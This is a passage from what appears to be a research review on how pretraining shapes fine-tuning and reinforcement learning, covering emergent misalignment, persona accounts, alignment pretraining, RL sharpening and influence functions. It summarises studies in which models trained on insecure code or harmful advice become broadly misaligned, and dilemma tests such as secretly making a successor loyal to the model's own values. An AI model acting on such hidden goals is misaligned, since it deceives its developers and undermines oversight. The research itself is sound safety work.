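The accounts conflict most clearly over whether fine-tuning has the same effect as telling a model to play a villain. Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models instructed to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction, and +0.43 with eight harmful answers in the prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more than a general switch to an evil persona.

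However, the models differed widely around these averages. With the evil instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, and in the Olmo model it was about as strong as after fine-tuning. The persona selection model also does not require fine-tuning to change the character equally on every prompt. If the prompt helps determine which character the model plays, questions that resemble the training data may evoke the harmful character more strongly, which would explain why distance from that data predicts harm.

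So both explanations can be partly right. Another commenter in the discussion of *the persona selection model* proposed that training favours characters that are common in the pretraining text and close to what the model already does. This resembles gradient descent in linear regression, which ends at the solution nearest to its starting point.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found evidence for an account that combines the two explanations. They fine-tuned two models to show four behaviours, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The further it moved them, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlations were 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59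 for Llama.

Zhao and colleagues also changed this distance directly. They trained a model with a "playful" system prompt to answer as it would by default, then taught it flattery under that prompt. The gap between the rate of flattery under the playful prompt and the average under others fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points, so the flattery had spread more widely. Making the playful prompt resemble other characters also reduced the gap, though by less. They interpret the distance as one between personas, but their measurement includes any effect of the system prompt on the activations, so it could just as well be a distance between prompts.

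Mukherjee and colleagues found that the spread of a behaviour is also regular across models. Let p_in be the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic and p_out the rate on another topic. They converted both to a scale on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1, written Φ⁻¹, and found that

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

For each pair of topics, roughly the same α and β fit five models across many training settings, with some exceptions. For unsafe advice, the slope β depended on the topics, as the similarity account would suggest. Sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) was about as common on new topics as on the training topic, which one would expect of a character trait. Neither account would have predicted this difference between the two behaviours.

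The original security-course experiment can't show which account is right, because changing the requests changes both what the code suggests about its author and how similar the training prompts are to each test prompt. A better experiment would keep the prompts the same and vary only the answers. For example, researchers could write two sets of equally dangerous answers to the same medical questions. The writer would clearly want to hurt the patient in one set and would sincerely follow an outdated textbook in the other.

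Each test question would then be as far from one model's training prompts as from the other's. If only that distance matters, the models should become harmful on the same questions and to the same degree. If fine-tuning selects a character, the first model should become deceptive or cruel even on remote subjects, and the second should remain honest but out of date. The two sets of training answers would have to match in length and style, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data can strongly affect both misalignment and its reversal. Publishing the predictions before training would also show that they weren't made to fit the results.

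## What happens when the pretraining data are changed

Most of the fine-tuning experiments so far started from a finished pretrained model. They can show that fine-tuning uses something already in the model, but not that particular pretraining texts put it there. To show where it came from, researchers have to pretrain several models on different data and fine-tune them all in the same way. This is expensive, so the models are small by current standards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put the cost of training one model with 6.9 billion weights at about $35,000.

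### Text about AI systems

The web contains a lot of text about AI, including plots of films about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. Under the persona selection model, fine-tuning selects among characters that a language model learned from text. If this is right, text about AI could affect how an AI assistant behaves.

Tice and colleagues pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in a final stage called midtraining. One model received ordinary data. For another, the researchers used a keyword list to remove documents about AI, roughly 9% of the web text, and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. Other models received the ordinary data plus synthetic articles, lectures and stories about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The AI took the harmful option in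 one set of these documents and rejected it in the other. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text when added throughout. The researchers also tried adding them only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it.

Every model then went through the same fine-tuning, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tested the models before and after fine-tuning with questions that offered two options. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own values. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. The prompts told each model that it was an AI.

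| Change to the pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Well-behaved AI, added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI, added in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AI, added after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Badly behaved AI, added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Badly behaved AI, added in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% |
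| Badly behaved AI, added after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |

When added throughout, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 35.5 percentage points before fine-tuning and 28.6 points after it, so about 80% of the difference remained. With other system prompts, or none, 61% to 74% remained.

The documents about badly behaved AI had a less consistent effect. When added late in pretraining, they raised the rate by 22 to 29 points, of which about 6 remained after fine-tuning. But the model trained on them throughout ended up with a much lower rate than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. However, they had only one such model, and its misalignment had already dropped sharply early in midtraining for no obvious reason. They also could not afford to repeat runs with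 different random seeds, which can change results considerably, as Yang and Park found with their 278 models.

Chance is a much less likely explanation for the effect of the documents about a well-behaved AI. The researchers also added those documents to the data without other text about AI, which makes six models in total. After fine-tuning, each of the six chose the misaligned option between 10.6% and 20.2% of the time.

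These models seem to have learned how an AI acts in a certain kind of dilemma more than they acquired a better character in general. The synthetic documents described the same scenarios as the questions in the table, so the models had in effect read about the right answers. The result was similar on 1,503 questions from a textbook that had no matching documents. After fine-tuning, the rate was 38.8% with ordinary data and 9.6% with well-behaved AI added throughout. But these questions had the same format and covered similar dangers. Adding classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion worked much less well. On a personality test, fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the models in traits such as psychopathy.

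### How far a narrow change spreads

These results concern the model's behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning, but pretraining could also affect how the model generalises from narrow harmful examples. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four of their models on the bad medical, financial and sports advice that Turner and colleagues had used. All four developed emergent misalignment, including the one whose pretraining data had included text about well-behaved AI throughout, and none consistently did better than the others.

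This result is compatible with the persona selection model, because thousands of harmful examples could outweigh even a strong expectation of good behaviour. In the earlier calculation with three programmers, dividing the malicious one's starting probability by ten would only have delayed the point at which it became the most likely from the second example to the fourth. But the result does mean that a model can behave better at the start of fine-tuning without being any harder to corrupt.

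An experiment with an artificial language found that pretraining can change how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), each prompt is a task label followed by a sequence of three to six symbols. The model receives each symbol as a short string of tokens, which varies from one use to the next. There are twelve tasks and eight domains, and the domains differ in which symbols occur and the order in which they tend to follow one another.

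Every task has two valid answers, one labelled aligned and the other misaligned. The labels are arbitrary, since neither answer is harmful. In the easiest task, the aligned answer to the sequence A, B, C, D is D, the last symbol, and the misaligned answer is A, the first. In the hardest task, the symbols belong to two hidden groups. If A and C are in the first group, the aligned answer is A, C and the misaligned answer is B, D.

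Askin and colleagues pretrained four models with the design of GPT-2 small, which normally has about 124 million weights. The misaligned answers made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the pretraining examples. The rest of the procedure was the same for all four. The researchers fine-tuned each model on aligned answers in every domain and task, then gave it just eight training steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. Finally, they measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations of domain and task. They compared this with the rate in the combination they had trained:

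spread = misaligned rate elsewhere / misaligned rate in the trained combination

For the easy task, the pretraining data made little difference. The rate elsewhere was between 15% and 18% in all four models, and the spread was between about 0.27 and 0.31. For the hard task, the rate elsewhere rose from about 7% with the fewest misaligned examples in pretraining to about 15% with the most, and the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The rate in the trained combination must therefore have risen only from about 35% to 41%, so most of the increase elsewhere came from wider generalisation.

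Another possible explanation is that the models with more misaligned examples in pretraining still gave some misaligned answers after the aligned fine-tuning. But those answers would have raised the figures for both the easy and hard tasks, because both experiments started from the same four aligned models and tested nearly the same combinations. The figures for the easy task stayed flat.

Askin and colleagues suggest that a model needs training on the misaligned answer to a hard task before it can represent that answer in a way that works across domains. A little fine-tuning in one domain can then make the model give misaligned answers in others. This fits the theory that fine-tuning reuses features from pretraining, but the trend is based on one model at each proportion and required a large change in the data.

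### Differences that appear only with further training

Two models that do equally well after fine-tuning can still be affected differently by the next round of training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixed with none, some or all of a collection of texts about music. They then trained every model on the music texts until its loss on held-out music texts stopped improving, and finally on texts about chemistry.

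After the music stage, all the models had nearly the same loss on held-out music texts. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more of the music texts in pretraining had a lower loss on music, so they had forgotten less.

The models with early exposure had also read more about music in total, which might have caused the difference. So in a second experiment, every model read each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in the music stage. Moving more texts into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the music stage but better at it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues report that dividing the texts between pretraining and the music stage gave the best retention.

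They explain the result with a two-layer linear network in which each feature's strength is the product of two weights, as in the diagonal networks of Anguita and colleagues. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can grow, however useful the feature would be. Suppose some features are useful only for music. Pretraining without music leaves them at zero, so the music stage has to change features that other subjects also use, and chemistry training then overwrites those changes. A small amount of music in pretraining is enough to move these features off zero. The music stage can then strengthen them, and chemistry training does not change them because chemistry texts do not activate them. Real networks seldom have features at exactly zero, so this explanation describes a tendency at most.

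The order of the pretraining data can matter too. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with roughly 400,000 weights, judging from their dimensions. Each prompt showed four strings of five tokens with their answers, then a fifth string without an answer. In some prompts the answer was always the string's first token, and in others it was always the last, so the model had to work out from the examples which token to copy.

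In balanced pretraining, half the prompts followed each rule throughout. In imbalanced pretraining, 90% of the prompts followed one rule at the start, and that share gradually fell to 50%. All 100 models with imbalanced pretraining learned to apply both rules to new strings, but only 22 of the 100 with balanced pretraining did. The others mostly memorised their training examples.

The researchers then took the models that had learned both rules and fine-tuned them to refuse one task and keep doing the other. After imbalanced pretraining, the models rarely refused the wrong task. After balanced pretraining, they often did, especially early in fine-tuning.

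To see why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the pretrained models' second attention layer with its average, which removes the information it normally carries.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on copying the first token | Accuracy on copying the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

The models with balanced pretraining needed this layer for both tasks. Those with imbalanced pretraining needed it only to copy the first token, and mainly used the second feed-forward layer to copy the last. By copying activations from one prompt into another, the researchers found that the circuits for the two tasks overlapped somewhat but were largely separate. Refusal training then changed behaviour through the parts of the network that already performed the tasks, so it is hard to switch off only one task if both use the same part.

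This experiment changed the amount of data for each task as well as the order. A share that falls steadily from 90% to 50% averages 70%, so the models with imbalanced pretraining were also trained on more of one task overall. A second experiment mostly avoided this problem. Its training text was short profiles of people, some of which broke rules such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". The share of rule-breaking profiles either rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining or stayed at 40%, so the totals were similar. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on profiles that followed the rules.

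Afterwards, both groups almost never broke a rule when writing profiles freely. But when asked what Bob's job was, the models that had seen mostly rule-following profiles early on gave less probability to a wrong answer. As with the music texts, an ordinary test would not have shown the effect of pretraining.

### Comparing the changes

Of these changes to pretraining, adding documents about well-behaved AI most clearly affected how a model behaved straight after fine-tuning. It was also the most direct change, because the documents described almost exactly the behaviour that the researchers measured. The proportion of misaligned answers in the artificial language made a difference on one task but not on another. Some of the main effects of timing and order appeared later, when further training could erode the model's abilities.

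The findings on timing seem to conflict. In the music experiment, mixing the new material into pretraining worked better, while Bruijns and colleagues found it better to keep two tasks apart. This may be because their tasks compete. The same string requires different answers under the two rules, whereas learning about music seldom makes a model wrong about the rest of the web. Mixing could give compatible subjects their own features and still push competing tasks into a shared circuit, but nobody has tested this directly.

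Tice and colleagues found that text about AI changed the pretrained model most when it came last, but fine-tuning then undid more of the change. During fine-tuning, the misaligned rate rose by 13.5 points for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI only after midtraining, compared with 3.2 points for the model trained on such documents throughout. This resembles the advantage of early exposure in the music experiment, but the second model was also trained on about eleven times as many synthetic tokens, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

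### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Feng and colleagues provide the most useful evidence here because they repeated their experiments on models with one billion weights. Early exposure again helped models remember music, and it also helped them retain what they had learned from Tulu 3, a modern collection of example conversations. With FLAN, an older set of instructions, early exposure had improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one at 135 million weights, but it did not noticeably do so at one billion. Mixing a little web text into the second stage also lost most of its benefit for this trade-off in the larger models.

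The researchers looked for signs of the same effect in OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion weights. They took a version that had been fine-tuned on example conversations and trained it on chemistry. It forgot least about the conversations that the original pretrained model already predicted well. Among conversations that the fine-tuned version predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot these familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. Early exposure would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not control OLMo 2's pretraining data, and familiar conversations may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

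Experiments on larger models partly support the results from the artificial language. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful answers, the harmful behaviour spread more easily to the same kind of request on another topic than to another kind of request, as it had in their small models. It is unknown whether the proportion of harmful text in pretraining affects this spread in natural language, because testing this would require pretraining many large models.

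The results on training order are the hardest to apply to large language models. These models learn thousands of overlapping skills from the same text, so a developer could not easily choose which to teach first. Bruijns and colleagues got similar results when they used models with four layers instead of two, but they say it is unclear how far the effect extends to larger models.

Adding documents about well-behaved AI may not help a commercial model as much as it helped the 6.9-billion-weight models, even though these are the closest to commercial ones. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size that never received their synthetic documents. With the same prompt as in the table, these models chose the misaligned option 13.0% and 13.6% of the time, almost as rarely as the model with well-behaved AI added throughout. OLMo 3's fine-tuning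 was similar but longer and included reinforcement learning. Its pretraining was also different, so the comparison can't show which of these lowered the rate. But ordinary training can evidently reach about the same score, so the extra documents may help a more thoroughly trained model less.

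## What reinforcement learning takes from the pretrained model

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model answers it was very unlikely to give before, whereas reinforcement learning trains on answers the model has sampled itself. The pretrained model therefore supplies the first training examples as well as the initial weights.

### Learning from sampled answers

The basic method is called the policy gradient. After the model samples an answer y to a prompt x, the update is

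new weights = old weights + η × A × slope of log p(y | x)

Here η is the learning rate, and the advantage A measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other answers. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula, but y comes from the dataset and A is always 1.

In GRPO, a popular version, the model answers each prompt several times. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Some variants also divide this difference by the spread of the rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one of four answers is right, the right answer's advantage is 0.75 and each wrong answer's is −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

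An answer that the model never samples gets no direct reinforcement. The chance that an answer with probability p appears at least once in k samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In 64 samples, an answer with a probability of 5% appears at least once about 96% of the time, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about 0.6% of the time. The rare answer can still become more likely even if it is never sampled, because updates for other answers change weights that also affect its probability.

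### Sharpening or discovery?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning. The base models were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained versions solved more problems with one try, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of tries. On one test, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

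Both results can be true because pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds in one attempt, while pass@k requires only one success in k attempts and so benefits from variety. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

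The base models' scores do not seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read a base model's answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small Qwen model seemed to solve only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 samples.

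A high pass@64 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 64 answers is right. Greater reliability can also make new tasks feasible. If a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 50% of the time, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could take a model beyond its base, and later experiments suggest that it can. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of problems that the base model failed in every sample. Training with more detailed rewards at first, and then with rewards only for complete success, led to a sudden jump from failure to mastery. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning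 on solutions to the same questions came first, reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32, perhaps because the model had less left to discover.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, in which a base model with a trillion weights was trained through reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions. The paper reports that the model first became able to solve a wider range of problems, then became more reliable within that range. After this first stage of training, it solved 84.2% of the problems in AIME 2026, a difficult American school competition, with one try each, compared with 65.3% for a model with 104 billion weights. The larger model reached 92.5% after fine-tuning on its own shortened solutions and a second round of reinforcement learning. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw in smaller models is therefore not a general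 limit.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that a training objective that rewards success in at least one of k tries shifts training toward problems the model rarely solves and away from those it already solves reliably.

### How rare is too rare?

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard but within the model's reach. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) found that the training budget partly determines which problems are within reach.

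Researchers pretrained small models on nine million text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, so after two failures the player should switch to another tool, such as a hammer. When the pretraining games showed this switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, the models learned it in nine of ten reinforcement-learning runs with small groups. When the games showed it in 1 in 232 or less, the models learned it in none of 90 runs. They even switched less often than before, because training kept rewarding them for using the key.

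With four or eight times the training budget, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when its initial success rate was 1 in 232. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, which the researchers calculated from the base model before training. A run had an even chance of learning the switch when this number was about 35. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and groups of 64, reaching that number would take about 5,500 groups, though the threshold will differ in other tasks.

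In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle tested or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that pretraining had created one shared mechanism for switching, but they did not examine the models' internals. If they are right, reinforcement learning can spread a rare behaviour widely when pretraining has linked it to others.

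### Improvement from random rewards

Pretraining can affect the outcome of reinforcement learning even when the rewards contain no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding only answers that matched wrong solutions added 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with such rewards. The training was the same, so the difference probably comes from what the models had already learned.

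Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. The increase in code can't fully explain the rise in accuracy, because if each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, using code every time would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to only 60.9%.

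It is also puzzling that random rewards favour anything, since their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can push a token's probability from its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the rule applies, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do.

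*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations: the Qwen model had already seen the test, or stronger models benefit more. In support of the first, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean test. In support of the second, some models outside the Qwen family also improved, and the clipping effect may be too small to matter.

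Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, favour the first of these explanations. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on this test, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But memorised tests may not explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two checkpoints of OLMo-2 responded differently to the same sampled answers and random rewards, so the result must also depend on the state of the model being trained.

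### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess

Qwen and Llama differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which part of pretraining matters. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore used chess to control the whole training process. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a chess puzzle before choosing one. These continuations came from a pretrained model, so they resembled what the models would write anyway. Finally, reinforcement learning gave a model a reward of 1 if it got every move of a puzzle right and 0 otherwise.

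The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 to 680 million weights. On puzzles of medium to high difficulty, pass@1 approximately followed

pass@1 = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at C₀, and g is the improvement from each tenfold increase in C.

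Models with a lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at the smallest reference amount of reinforcement learning to −0.99 at the largest. Models pretrained on more data tended both to score higher and to improve faster. The rate of improvement, g, had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and a weaker positive correlation with model size.

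Reinforcement learning achieved little when it started from a weakly pretrained model, so the best way to divide a computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on the budget's size. For the 20-million-weight model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

Pretraining loss may be less informative for comparing models with the same size and training. Yang and Park's 278 models had similar losses but generalised very differently after fine-tuning, whereas losses in the chess experiment varied with model size and the amount of data.

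As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, success with many tries improved much less. In the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell. Shen and colleagues could examine why, because they could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. Pure sharpening would raise all the old probabilities to the same power α and rescale them to add up to 100%:

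p_new(move) ∝ p_old(move)^α

With α = 2, for example, moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would change to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The models became sharper on average, but no single α fitted well, and the best value varied considerably between positions.

On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposing effects help explain why pass@1 rose without a consistent gain in pass@16.

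A move with a probability below 5% can still be within reach. At 4%, it would appear at least once in 64 samples about 93% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can reorder a model's preferences, but weaker evidence that it finds moves the model would almost never have tried. In their written reasoning, the models also came to consider more alternatives and propose better moves, but they still struggled with continuations longer than five moves.

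Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern outside chess. They pretrained a language model with a billion weights, mainly on mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Later checkpoints improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. The checkpoints all came from one pretraining run with one model size, so the result supports the effect of more pretraining but does not test the whole formula.

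### Why the model stays close to its starting point

Reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of its earlier ability.

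The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured on prompts from the new task:

KL = average of log(p_original(y) / p_new(y)) over the original model's answers y

The measure of difference between the two models is zero if they give every answer the same probability. A curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task. In the image task, measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

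Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer A 30% and correct answer B 10%. Keeping only its correct samples leaves 75% A and 25% B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution with only correct answers is closer to the original in reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new model's answers. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent. The divergence is about 0.92 for the 75/25 split. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that always gives B would also make the model fully correct, but the divergence would be about 2.30.

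Real updates can change the balance between A and B. If the model had one adjustable score for each answer, the first step would on average raise A's score three times as much as B's, because the model samples A three times as often. A would end up with more than 75%. This is one way training can reduce the variety of a model's answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model trains on its own answers, not because it is penalised for wrong ones. A model trained only on its own correct answers kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved more like supervised fine-tuning.

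Supervised fine-tuning can have the same advantage if the answers it trains on are close to what the original model would give. In the image task, training on the outputs of a model that had gone through reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. Training on correct labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as small as possible caused even less.

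## What it means to say that a training example caused an output

Training data attribution traces something a model has done back to the training examples that caused it. Suppose the polite cooking model has thanked a user for a question about tax, and its developer suspects that one of the 3,000 training answers caused this. The most direct test is to train the model again without that answer and see whether the reply changes.

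Researchers call the output under investigation the query. They usually measure it with a single number, such as the model's loss on the words of its reply, and define the leave-one-out effect of a training example z as

effect of z = query loss after training without z − query loss after training with z

A positive effect means that removing the example makes the reply less likely, so the example supported it. An example with a negative effect worked against the reply. The definition does not include resemblance, so a training answer may have no effect even if it also thanks its user, and an example may have a large effect without sharing any words with the reply.

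Measuring every example this way takes one training run per example. One of Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 to train. At that price, testing a million documents would cost $35 billion, and pretraining collections contain far more than a million documents.

### The influence function

In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel introduced the influence function, which estimates how a result would change if one observation counted for slightly more or less. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning. The method calculates how the trained weights would respond to a tiny change in an example's importance, then extrapolates linearly to removing the example completely.

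Training minimises the average loss over n examples, and at a minimum the gradient of that average (the list of its slopes, one per weight) is zero. Now add a small extra weight ε to the example z. The minimum moves to a place where

gradient of the average loss + ε × gradient of the loss on z = 0

The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a small shift, the gradient of the average loss is therefore about H × shift, which gives

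shift ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the query gives the estimate:

effect of z ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the query) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z)

The gradient of the loss on z measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights, and it tends to be large for examples that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same pull moves the weights only a hundredth as far, because moving them in that direction raises the loss on the other examples more steeply. The gradient of the query measures how much the change in the weights affects the output in question.

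Many papers drop the factor 1/n, which does not affect the ranking of examples. Koh and Liang also reverse the sign, because they report the effect of giving an example more weight instead of removing it. *Under the Influence* uses the convention adopted here, in which a positive score for a loss means support.

The inverse Hessian can change whether a training example appears to help or harm a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the formula, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. When they included it, many of those images turned out to be harmful.

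### Removing one number from a mean

Suppose a model has one weight, m, which is also its prediction, and its training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The value of m that minimises squared error is their mean, 3. Without the 6, the mean is 2, so the true change in the estimate from removing that example is −1.

Here the query is the estimate itself, so its gradient is 1. The loss on the 6 is (m − 6)², which has a slope of 2(3 − 6) = −6 at m = 3. The average loss has a curvature of 2. The influence function therefore predicts a change of

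(1/4) × 1 × (−6 / 2) = −0.75

The prediction is too small because the formula removes the gradient of the 6 but keeps its curvature. Each example adds 2 to the curvature of the total loss, so the formula uses all four examples and gives −6/8 = −0.75. Three examples remain after the removal, so the correct change is −6/6 = −1. This corrected calculation is a Newton step. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, prove that the Newton step is exact for quadratic losses like this one. However, it needs a new inverse Hessian for every removal. When removing one number from a million, the plain influence function would be off by only one part in a million.

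The query can also be a loss, such as the squared error on a new number, 5. That error is 4 with all the training examples and 9 without the 6, so removing the 6 raises it by 5. The gradient of the query is 2(3 − 5) = −4, so the influence function estimates a rise of −4 × −0.75 = 3. The sign is right, since including the 6 moves the prediction closer to 5. The size is further off than before because the squared error on the new number also curves as the prediction changes, while the formula uses a straight-line approximation.

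### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss there curves upwards in every direction, and that removing an example changes the model only slightly. Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, meets these conditions well with some regularisation. When Koh and Liang removed images from such a classifier's training set, the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones.

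Large networks usually violate the first two conditions. Developers tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and an overparameterised model has flat directions, where the curvature is zero, so its Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction.

Damping makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be wrong. The earlier model that learns w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 from a single example starts at (0, 0), ends at (1, 2) and predicts 1 for the input (1, 0). Without the example, its weights would have stayed at (0, 0) and its prediction at 0. Yet the influence function gives an effect of zero with any amount of damping, because the model fits the example perfectly and the example's gradient is therefore zero. Zero would be the correct effect of removing the example and continuing to train the finished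 model, since nothing would then move the weights away from (1, 2).

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that much of the mismatch in real networks has this kind of explanation. They divided the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original weights, while the influence function describes changes around the finished ones.
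- Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the finished weights.
- If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

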